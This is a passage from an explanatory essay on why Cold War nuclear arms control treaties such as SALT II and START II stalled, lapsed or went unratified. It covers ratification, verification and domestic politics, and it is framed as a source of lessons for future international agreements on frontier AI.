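# Why arms control treaties stalled, lapsed or went unratified, and what that means for agreements on frontier AI

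## How arms control treaties take effect, are checked and end

Arms control treaties are binding agreements in which states limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their long-range nuclear forces in 1969, and the United States continued negotiating with Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Some of the resulting treaties worked much as intended. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, stayed in force for fifteen years, and both sides met its limits.

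Four others did less well. SALT II, which came out of the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, never reached ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding. Both countries' legislatures approved START II, but it never took effect. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, then collapsed over a Russian missile that the United States considered a violation. New START is the hardest of the four to call a failure, since it lasted as long as its text allowed. But Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and the two governments had no successor ready when it expired in February 2026.

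Researchers, company leaders and some officials have proposed international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. After signing such an agreement, governments would have to get it approved at home, monitor compliance and keep it in force. At least one of the nuclear treaties failed at each of these stages.

| Treaty | Signed | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Entry into force | How it ended |
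|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Not ratified; no Senate vote | Not ratified | Never | Both sides pledged to observe it anyway; President Reagan abandoned it in May 1986 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Senate approval, January 1996 | Parliamentary approval, April 2000 | Never | Russia renounced it on 14 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Ratified | Ratified | June 1988 | US withdrawal, August 2019 |
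| New START | 8 April 2010 | Ratified | Ratified | 5 February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 |

### Missiles, warheads and defences

In these treaties, a delivery vehicle is a missile or bomber that carries a nuclear warhead to its target. SALT II, START II and New START covered "strategic" forces: heavy bombers, submarine-launched missiles, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and fly more than 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from about 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

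One missile can carry several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to a separate target. MIRVs make counting hard because satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are inside the missile's nose. SALT II therefore classified launchers by type, under a rule set out in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979). Once a party had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it actually held.

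MIRVs also allow breakout, a rapid build-up beyond agreed limits before the other side can respond. A state can meet a lower limit by moving warheads from its missiles into storage, and can later put them back. Russian opponents of START II objected that the United States could do this with its submarine missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's history *START II*.

Missile defence affects arms control because its value depends on how many warheads the attacker has. Interceptors that could stop a few dozen warheads hardly matter against thousands, but they matter more after each round of cuts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept such defences small, and what happened to it strongly affected START II. In New START's preamble, the parties recognise this connection and expect it to become more important as arsenals shrink.

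### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making and ending treaties. The United States signed the Convention but has never ratified it, though the State Department accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 14, states can agree that a treaty they have signed must also be ratified before it binds them. All four treaties worked this way. Until then, Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

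In the United States, the president sends the signed treaty to the Senate for its advice and consent. The package must include a formal assessment of verification signed by the Secretary of State (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009), so the Senate has to consider from the start whether the United States could detect cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee may then report the treaty to the full Senate or decline to act. If the committee reports it, the Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which needs two thirds of the senators present and voting. When all 100 vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block the treaty. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, six more than the 65 it needed with 97 senators voting. The president can ratify a treaty only after the Senate has approved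 the resolution.

The Senate does not have to vote on a treaty. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, but treaties stay before the Senate indefinitely, so one without enough votes can remain there for decades. For example, President Carter asked the Senate not to consider SALT II after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* records that nobody took it up again.

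The two-thirds rule also shapes treaties before they are signed. Officials under President Nixon identified Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, as the key vote on the agreement that would follow SALT I, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history of the SALT period. Nixon let Jackson choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

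The Senate can attach reservations, understandings and declarations to its consent by a simple majority. Some only record how the Senate reads a clause. Others change the treaty's terms, and if the treaty has two parties, the other government then has to agree to the change.

Russia's constitution requires both houses of parliament, the Duma and the Federation Council, to approve a treaty. The Duma needs 226 votes, and it approved START II in April 2000 by 288 to 131. It too attached conditions. The ratification law barred Russia from completing ratification until the United States approved 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty, but the Clinton administration never sent those agreements to the Senate (Woolf 2006, *Nuclear Arms Control*).

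That condition kept START II from taking effect because it blocked the last step. A treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, when and how its own text provides. Treaties between Washington and Moscow usually require an exchange of documents called instruments of ratification. The two countries exchanged them for New START on 5 February 2011 but never did so for START II. Reference works often list START II as ratified by both sides, which is right in the loose sense that both legislatures approved it. But neither state was ever legally bound by it, so in June 2002 Russia renounced only the interim duty that came with its signature.

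### How a treaty ends

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to end as its own terms provide, or at any time if all the parties agree. The simplest case is expiry, which is how New START ended. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 2010, set a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. In February 2021 the two governments extended it for the full five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the central limits for another year, and the United States did not respond. The treaty's expiry ended both countries' obligations without either having to accuse the other of a violation.

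Withdrawal is also lawful under Article 54 where the treaty has an exit clause. US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties use a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which the National Academies reprint, had such a clause with six months' notice; New START required three. The departing state judges for itself whether it has met the test. It must name the events in its notice, but nobody has to agree that they were extraordinary. If either party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends. A treaty with no exit clause is harder to leave. Article 56 allows withdrawal from it only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

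Suspension pauses the duty to perform a treaty without ending the treaty. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows it where the treaty provides for it or all parties consent. New START had no suspension clause and the United States did not consent, so Russia needed some other legal ground for the suspension it announced in February 2023. Even during a valid suspension, Article 72 requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

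One such ground is material breach. Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty violates a provision essential to its object or purpose, or repudiates the treaty without legal basis, the other may terminate it or suspend it in whole or in part. The procedure is slow. The complaining state must notify the other and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If the accused state objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. A state that learns of a breach and carries on as if the treaty were sound may even lose the right to invoke it, under Article 45. A supreme-interests clause asks for much less, and a government that believes the other side is cheating can cite the cheating as its extraordinary event. (Article 62 also recognises a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis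 of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.)

### Checking compliance

Verification is how one state judges whether another is keeping to an agreement. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) divides it into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Treaty language is part of verification because monitors need to know what to look for. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 but contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so neither side could have confirmed the other's count, however good its satellites were.

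Most of the information comes from national technical means, which are satellites, radars and electronic listening posts that a state operates from outside the other's territory. The phrase dates from the ABM Treaty, according to *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The superpowers would have run these systems for intelligence anyway, but the treaties added a promise not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them. SALT II extended the promise to telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, and banned encryption that impeded verification. But it did not specify which data verification required, so the state testing the missile decided what it could encrypt.

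*SALT II*, a paper by Milburn and Watman (1979) for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, roughly calculates how likely these tools were to catch a secret new weapon. Such a weapon has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. Milburn and Watman thought the real odds of detection were much better than even. But their calculation treats the four stages as independent, which is generous. A state that hides its testing well will probably hide its production well too, which would raise the chance of missing everything above 6 percent.

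From the late 1980s, the treaties also required the parties to cooperate on verification. The INF Treaty required detailed data exchanges on the number and location of missiles, and on-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed rules. START I also let inspectors check at short notice how many warheads a deployed missile carried, which directly addressed the MIRV problem. Inspection rights can expire before the treaty does. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. These inspections ended in 2001, so neither side could request one when the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014.

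Each treaty also had a consultative commission, where the parties discussed how to carry it out and tried to settle complaints, sometimes successfully. In 1995 the United States objected that Russia had launched a satellite on a converted SS-25 missile without the inspection and notices START I required. After talks in the START I commission, the two sides reached a final agreement in November 1997, as Woolf recounts. But a commission cannot rule against a party. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a November 2016 meeting of the INF commission at which both sides raised their concerns but made no progress on them.

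No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so US officials had to decide how much verification was enough. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied unattainable certainty, and that they graded their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low. In the 1970s the standard was "adequate" verification, which meant high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed the Soviet Union would break rules even where it gained no military edge, and that tolerating this was politically damaging. Its standard of "effective" verification therefore covered smaller violations as well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* stressed that the new standard also put more weight on on-site inspection.

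The two standards differed less than the argument over them suggested. Woolf cites 1988 testimony in which Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser, defended the INF Treaty by claiming high but not perfect confidence of detecting a militarily meaningful force, which is close to the older test. The political climate probably mattered more than the wording of either standard. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. Many critics in the 1970s and 1980s worried instead that the United States would detect a violation and then do nothing.

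### Domestic politics, verification and linkage

Most explanations for why these treaties failed involve one or more of three causes: domestic politics, verification and linkage. Domestic politics is the cause when, for reasons that arise inside the country, a government cannot or will not get the treaty approved, or a later government turns against it. Verification is the cause when one party cannot tell whether the other is complying, or the two cannot settle a dispute about compliance. Linkage is the cause when a party makes progress on one agreement conditional on behaviour or concessions in another matter. That matter may be closely related to the treaty, as missile defence is to missile cuts, or unrelated.

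These causes can act together and are easy to confuse. Woolf emphasises that deciding whether an ambiguous activity counts as a violation is a political judgment. A senator who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can therefore always object that its verification is inadequate. Linkage usually matters only when a domestic actor takes it up. The Duma put off START II after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and cancelled a debate set for April 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, though neither war changed the number of warheads the treaty allowed. A year later, after Vladimir Putin had replaced Boris Yeltsin and Russians had elected a new Duma, the treaty passed with 62 votes to spare. The disputes over Iraq and Yugoslavia had delayed it only while domestic support was weak. The condition about missile defence outlasted the change of president and parliament, and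 kept the treaty from ever taking effect.

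## SALT II: signed in 1979, never ratified

SALT II made the least progress of the four treaties. Three American presidents spent more than six years negotiating it, but the Senate never voted on it. Counts of senators' intentions from 1979 suggest that the treaty was already in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which popular accounts usually blame for its failure.

### From Vladivostok to Vienna

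The SALT II talks opened in November 1972. Both governments wanted to replace the SALT I Interim Agreement, which had frozen their missile launchers at unequal numbers. The United States had 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union 2,348, according to totals from the figures in Matthew Oyos's article for *American Diplomacy* (1996). The Nixon administration had accepted the gap because the United States was ahead in MIRVs and heavy bombers. Senator Henry Jackson objected and got Congress to demand equal numbers in the next agreement.

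In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal limits through 1985. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The Federation of American Scientists, in its history of the talks, calls the meeting a major breakthrough, and the final treaty kept the framework agreed there. But the two leaders did not settle what to do about two new weapons, the American long-range cruise missile (a small pilotless aircraft that flies low to avoid radar) and a Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire.

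If Backfire was a heavy bomber, each one counted against the 2,400 ceiling, and the Soviet Union would have to scrap another weapon to keep it. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, by an air force colonel (Croker, 1980), follows the argument through two administrations. US agencies broadly agreed that the Soviet Union was deploying Backfire against targets in Europe and at sea, and that it could just about reach the United States without refuelling on a one-way flight at high altitude. Henry Kissinger, Ford's Secretary of State, told reporters straight after Vladivostok that Backfire would not count. Jackson's office complained, and Kissinger then let the American delegation argue that it did. In January 1976 he offered to leave it out of the ceiling if the Soviet Union built no more than 275 before 1982, but could not get an agreement. Ford, worried about Ronald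 Reagan's challenge for the Republican nomination, gave up on a treaty for that year.

Instead of finishing Ford's treaty, President Carter asked for much deeper cuts. He was "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward", as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on SALT II (2013). Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took the plan to Moscow in March 1977, with a fallback that kept the Vladivostok numbers and left Backfire and cruise missiles for later talks. The Soviet government rejected both. Carter had made his proposals public before Moscow received them, criticised Soviet human rights at the same time, and discarded a bargain that Brezhnev had struck in person.

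The two sides then worked out a compromise in three parts. A treaty lasting through 1985 would contain somewhat tighter versions of the Vladivostok limits. A protocol lasting to the end of 1981 would cover subjects on which they could not reach a longer agreement, such as mobile ICBMs and cruise missiles launched from land or sea. A statement of principles would promise real reductions in SALT III. They had most of this outline by late 1977 but took another year and a half to complete it. The Soviet government postponed the signing summit when the United States recognised the People's Republic of China in December 1978, which Oyos estimates caused three or four months of the delay.

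The dispute over the Soviet Backfire bomber nearly spoiled the summit too. In Vienna in June 1979, Brezhnev read out a promise not to give the bomber intercontinental range or increase its production rate. Carter asked him to confirm that the current rate was thirty a year. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and the argument continued the next day, when Brezhnev confirmed the figure. He and Carter signed the treaty on 18 June, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later.

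### What the treaty limited

SALT II had four main ceilings, each inside the one above it.

| Ceiling for each side | What counted against it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles launched from aircraft |
| 1,320 | Launchers for MIRVed missiles, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
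| 1,200 | Launchers for MIRVed missiles |
| 820 | Launchers for MIRVed ICBMs |

A side with the maximum of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs could have 380 more for MIRVed missiles on submarines before it reached the 1,200 limit on MIRVed missile launchers. It could then equip 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, but each additional bomber of this kind had to replace a MIRVed missile. The remaining 930 places under the 2,250 ceiling were for single-warhead missiles and bombers without long-range cruise missiles. The lowest ceiling applied to MIRVed ICBMs, which worried American planners most because accurate land-based missiles with many warheads could destroy the other side's silos in a first strike.

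The treaty also stopped some kinds of growth that a count of launchers would not show. Neither side could add warheads to its existing types of ICBM or build more fixed ICBM silos. Each could introduce only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light and could carry at most ten warheads.

SALT II required little disarmament. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, from spring 1979, the United States had about 2,240 launchers and was already below the final ceiling. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 250, probably ICBMs from the early 1960s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the treaty mainly because it would make the arms race more predictable. He argued that without it, both sides would build more as a hedge, and the United States would spend an extra $30 billion over ten years.

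### Silos, test signals and listening posts

SALT II counted launchers by type, whatever they held, which used up some of each side's allowance. Suppose the Soviet Union has 300 silos of one type, 200 holding a missile with six warheads and 100 holding a single-warhead version of the same missile. If each silo counted for what was in it, the Soviet Union would use 200 of its 820 places and have 620 left. Under the treaty all 300 count, so it has 520 left and has given up 100 places for MIRVed missiles it does not have. In return, American analysts do not need to know which silos hold which version. Secretly replacing the 100 single-warhead missiles with six-warhead ones would add 500 warheads but no uncounted MIRVed launchers, because the treaty already counts all 300 silos as MIRVed.

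The rule depended on the United States noticing the first test with several warheads, which required telemetry. Telemetry also helped show whether a missile was really new, so the treaty's loosely worded ban on encrypting it mattered for both purposes. American negotiators wanted to count a missile as a new type if its size changed by more than 5 percent. The Soviet side accepted this limit for increases but wanted to be able to shrink existing missiles by up to 12 percent.

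SALT II also banned production, testing and deployment of the Soviet SS-16, an ICBM. The missile appeared to share components with the shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty did not limit, and the United States feared that it could not tell deployments of the two apart.

During the Iranian revolution in early 1979, the CIA lost the listening posts in Iran that it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. This mattered a great deal to Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, who favoured arms control but would not vote for a treaty that the United States could not check. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that no significant violation could escape detection, but Glenn was not reassured. The administration had already handled him badly. In November 1977 he had asked for a simple table showing how well the United States could monitor each weapon. *The Politics of Arms Control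 and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) recounts that he waited until June 1978 for a document, which came from a middle-level official without the endorsement of the President or the head of the CIA.

The Senate Intelligence Committee was more positive. It also found that the Soviet Union would be free to hide more without a treaty. The White House stressed this second point in a statement that the American Presidency Project reproduces as *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. That is a strong argument for an imperfectly verifiable agreement, since rejecting it would not have reopened the posts in Iran. But it did little to reassure a senator who wanted to know whether the United States would catch a violation. In October 1979, Glenn offered two amendments in the Foreign Relations Committee, one forbidding any interference with American monitoring of test signals and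 one requiring notice of ICBM tests inside Soviet territory. The committee defeated both. Glenn said afterwards that his vote depended on whether the United States could rebuild what it had lost.

### The case against the treaty

The best-organised opposition came from people who thought the treaty confirmed American decline. The most prominent group was the Committee on the Present Danger, a private organisation set up to warn the public about Soviet military power. One of its leading members was Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator who had tried to bring the Backfire bomber into the talks as early as 1973. Nitze and his allies argued that the Soviet Union was gaining a strategic advantage and would use it to make the United States back down in a crisis.

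The critics' main technical complaint was about heavy missiles. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for very large ICBMs, and the treaty barred any increase, so the United States could not build its own. Heavy missiles had more throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry towards its targets, and with MIRVs each could carry many accurate warheads. The critics feared that these warheads could destroy the American Minuteman missiles in their silos. But SALT II had not created this problem, and defenders of the treaty could reasonably say that Minuteman was in danger with or without it. Defeating the treaty would also have removed its limits on how many warheads each Soviet missile could carry.

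The Backfire bomber mattered much less militarily but was probably more useful to the treaty's opponents. The Soviet Union already had enough missiles to hit every important American target more than once. But as Croker noted, a senator could justify a "no" vote to constituents by pointing to a bomber that could reach America but did not count towards the treaty's limits. Brezhnev made things worse with a written promise that the Soviet Union did not intend to give Backfire intercontinental range, which it already marginally had, or to extend its range by refuelling in flight, although the aircraft came with a refuelling probe. When Carter added that any significant upgrade would break the promise, the Soviet side answered that American interpretations did not bind it. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, also disliked the exclusion of Backfire and did not rule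 out that a better treaty had been possible, but he told senators that "we didn't negotiate a better one, we negotiated this one".

Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, did not think the Backfire bomber important and was roughly neutral on the treaty itself. He wanted defence spending to rise by about 5 percent a year for five years, and he would oppose SALT II without a commitment to that increase. Carter could meet this kind of demand without renegotiating with Moscow. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, endorsed the treaty in October 1979 after Carter assured him in writing that the new MX intercontinental missile and new cruise missiles would go ahead.

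Each such promise made the treaty harder to defend as arms control. George McGovern, a liberal Democrat from South Dakota, complained that both sides would more than triple their nuclear warheads between the start of SALT and the treaty's expiry. He would vote for SALT II only if the Senate also called for yearly reductions in SALT III, which meant that Carter could not count on the left. The Foreign Relations Committee unanimously agreed to McGovern's declaration calling for these reductions, and the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) praised this as a way to get deep cuts later.

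Public support was also falling. Platt reports NBC and Associated Press polls in which 72 percent favoured the agreement in April 1979, 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September. The opposition campaign may have contributed, but the drop probably reflected distrust of the Soviet Union and of Carter more than objections to the treaty's terms. A March poll for the Committee on the Present Danger itself had found that a large majority knew nothing of substance about the terms, and Americans continued to support arms control in general by wide margins.

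### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

Vance opened the Senate hearings in July by warning senators not to try to improve the treaty, which he said was realistically as good as the United States could get. Within days the hearings also had to deal with Soviet troops in Cuba. An intelligence review that spring had found a Soviet ground unit there, and an intelligence report had called it a "combat brigade". *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) says that someone leaked the report to Richard Stone, a Florida Democrat who opposed the treaty. Stone raised the matter at a closed meeting of the Foreign Relations Committee in mid-July, and newspapers were reporting it by 21 July. Vance, Brown and the director of the CIA denied that Soviet forces in Cuba had grown. Frank Church, the committee's chairman and a supporter of the treaty, backed them.

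At the end of August the administration began telling members of Congress that the brigade existed. Church called a press conference in Boise, Idaho, on 30 August and demanded that the troops leave. A week later, according to *Standoff in Cuba*, an article written during the dispute, he saw "no likelihood whatever" that the Senate would approve SALT II while the troops stayed.

On 7 September, Carter told reporters that the brigade had 2,000 to 3,000 troops and about 40 tanks, had no means of attacking the United States, and had perhaps been in Cuba for years. He also repeated Vance's statement of two days earlier that "this status quo is not acceptable". That committed him to changing a situation he had just described as harmless and possibly years old, and he had no way to do it. Vance met the Soviet ambassador five times and Gromyko twice, according to The National Interest's *The Other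 Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*. Moscow replied that the unit was there to train Cubans and would stay.

In a televised address on 1 October, Carter settled for Soviet assurances about the brigade's mission. Uncommitted senators were unimpressed. According to a press report in the CIA's *(Sanitized) Newspaper Articles*, Henry Bellmon, an Oklahoma Republican, accused Carter of talking like a gullible pacifist, and S. I. Hayakawa of California wanted all discussion of SALT II suspended until the troops left.

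The administration damaged the treaty's chances by issuing a denial about the Soviet brigade in Cuba in July, and then by making a demand that it dropped within four weeks. Both gave wavering senators a reason to doubt Carter's judgment in the same months he was asking them to trust it on verification. The brigade itself did not change the nuclear balance or the treaty's terms.

### Two committees, two verdicts

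The Foreign Relations Committee began working through the treaty line by line on 15 October. It sorted proposed conditions into three classes: those that concerned only the US government, those that the United States would communicate to Moscow, and those that needed explicit Soviet agreement. Opponents concentrated on the third class, because a condition that Moscow would refuse could block the treaty without anyone having to vote against it. One of these "killer amendments" would have counted each Backfire bomber as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle. Eight of the committee's fifteen members had agreed to resist such proposals, and the amendment failed.

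The committee did adopt one condition that required Soviet agreement, which stated that Brezhnev's promise on Backfire was legally binding. The condition did not change the wording of the promise, which made it easier for Moscow to accept. In November the committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6, or 60 percent, short of the two thirds that the full Senate would need.

The Armed Services Committee had no formal authority over treaties but held its own hearings. In December it voted 10 to 0, with seven members voting "present", to issue a report that in effect opposed SALT II. A draft called the Backfire assurance false. The seven who abstained objected to issuing a report on a matter that belonged to another committee. They included Nunn, who was still undecided on the treaty, and Carl Levin of Michigan, who supported it. Even so, ten of seventeen senators who specialised in defence had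 gone on record against the treaty, and Jackson had presented the result to the press as the committee's view.

In December 1979, Carter was still bargaining with senators over the treaty. Nineteen of them, including Nunn, had written to him with serious concerns about the treaty and the military balance. Carter replied on 17 December that they should start meeting soon and that he was confident of finding common ground for prompt ratification (*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter, 1979).

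### Afghanistan and the missing votes

Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay consideration of the treaty on the Senate floor. Carter did not withdraw it, and both men said they still thought it served American security.

History.com's *Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty* gives the common view that the invasion effectively killed any chance of passage. This is right for 1980. Mohr (1980), in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, reported for the New York Times the day after Carter's request that almost everyone in Washington now expected the treaty to lose if the Senate debated it early that year. But the common view also implies that the treaty would have had a good chance without the invasion, and the evidence for that is weaker.

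In the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip and a supporter of the treaty, counted 40 senators firmly in favour, ten leaning that way, 20 undecided, ten likely to vote against and 20 firmly opposed. If no other senators changed position, Carter needed 17 of the 20 undecided to reach 67, while opponents needed only four to reach the 34 that would block the treaty. In late October, after the Cuba affair, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) quoted a Senate source who called the outcome "too close to call". According to Mohr, informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by his own newspaper, had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat even before the Iranian hostage crisis began in November. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and then opposed the treaty, later recalled that it had about 55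 votes and was "dead in the water" for months.

Rowny had reasons to remember it that way, but the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted the treaty, forecast in late November that it would probably pass with slight changes. It expected the administration to win the last votes by accepting a few conditions after checking them with Moscow. The two estimates are closer than they look. If Rowny's 55 is right and included none of the nineteen letter-writers, Carter had to win over twelve of them. Some, like Nunn, had set conditions he could meet, but others, like Hayakawa, probably had not. The treaty was therefore already short of votes before the invasion. Reaching 67 was still possible, though difficult, until the invasion ruled it out.

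Croker wrote in 1980 that Carter had the treaty moved to the bottom of the Senate's calendar soon after the committee approved it in November, because it lacked the votes, not because of Afghanistan. Croker may be partly right about the motive. Reagan said at the time that the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid defeat. But Croker's timing does not fit well with Carter's letter of 17 December, in which Carter was preparing for a floor debate, or with the formal request of 3 January.

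Platt argues that Carter was short of votes from the start because he managed the Senate badly, mostly before he signed the treaty. The first warning came early in 1977, when the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as chief negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. The 40 votes against him were six more than opponents would need to block a treaty. Platt thinks the White House should have campaigned hard for a large majority instead of hoping that the opposition would fade. Officials then presented SALT II as a modest step towards SALT III, which drew attention to its shortcomings. Carter worked hard to win over Jackson, whose support he almost certainly could not have won, and neglected Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who might have brought eight to ten moderates with him. Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, and in spring 1979 the administration turned down Baker's offer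 to act as a go-between.

Some of this is hindsight. Baker had just backed Carter's unpopular Panama Canal treaties and wanted to be president, and Platt concedes that Baker might have opposed SALT II whatever Carter did. The Warnke vote can also support the opposite conclusion. If forty senators distrusted the negotiator before there was a treaty to ratify, better briefings might not have moved many of them.

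The criticism of Carter's timing is more convincing. Dan Caldwell interviewed participants in the ratification debate for *The Dynamics of Domestic Politics and Arms Control* and concluded that Carter should have finished SALT II quickly and had it ratified as Nixon's treaty. Republicans would have found it harder to attack an agreement that Nixon and Ford had largely negotiated, and the Senate could have voted before the brigade and the invasion. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said in January 1981 that the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the administration had concluded it 8 to 12 months earlier. But Carter did not fully control the pace. Ford and Kissinger had already failed to resolve the disputes over Backfire and cruise missiles, and in March 1977 the Soviet government rejected both Carter's deep cuts and his fallback proposal. The fallback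 might have done better if Vance had presented it first, alone and in private.

For three years Carter had insisted that SALT II should stand on its merits, whatever the Soviet Union did elsewhere. He linked the treaty to Soviet conduct only at the end, when he had little choice because enough senators had already done so. Baker pointed out that the President had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat who supported the treaty, said that Carter still believed in it and was responding to the votes. With 75 firm supporters, Carter might have been able to wait a few months and try again, but he had only about 55, which was too few.

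### Observance without ratification, 1980–1986

In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. As signatories, both countries already had an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the pledges also covered its actual limits. In March, however, Carter said he might declare the treaty no longer in the national interest and tell Moscow that its terms had no legal force.

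Reagan had campaigned on scrapping the treaty and starting again, but in office he kept to it. In May 1982 he promised to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and Moscow again agreed. This required little of the United States at first, since its forces already fitted under the ceilings, and it gave American planners some idea of how large the Soviet force would be. Full compliance required more of the Soviet Union, which would have to dismantle about 250 launchers. Croker had argued in 1980 that the Soviet Union would surely not attempt this without a ratified treaty, which was one of his reasons for wanting the Senate to approve it.

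In 1984 and 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment. He still extended American restraint in June 1985, but added the condition that Moscow actively pursue reductions in the new arms talks in Geneva. SALT II would have expired at the end of that year if it had been in force. Reagan ended the policy of restraint on 26 May 1986. He announced that the United States would from then on base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure". He added that he expected no appreciable numerical growth in American forces.

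The limits had shaped policy for six years without ratification, under a president who had wanted to get rid of the treaty. That is a better record than one would expect from the Senate fight, and it suggests that two governments can keep to ceilings informally when the ceilings are close to what they already have. Reagan's exit shows that little protected the arrangement. If SALT II had been in force, he would have had to give notice under an exit clause or show that a Soviet breach justified ending the treaty. Without ratification, he needed only to decide and announce that the Soviets had not kept their word.

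## START II: ratified by both sides, never in force, 1993–2002

SALT II never reached a vote in the Senate. START II passed both legislatures by comfortable margins and still never bound anyone.

### The bargain of January 1993

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. Yeltsin called it "the treaty of hope", according to Joseph Cirincione's foreword to Alexander Pikayev's *Rise and Fall of START II* (1999). START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. START II was to cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 by the beginning of 2003, with no more than 1,750 on submarines. It was also to ban multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles.

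American officials cared most about the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. A silo missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, which gives the owner a reason to fire early rather than lose them. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that eliminating such missiles would significantly reduce the incentive for a first strike, according to the Congressional Record (1996). Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so putting multiple warheads on their missiles creates less of this danger. But banning multiple warheads only on land-based missiles also suited the United States, which had most of its warheads on submarines, while Russia relied on large land-based missiles.

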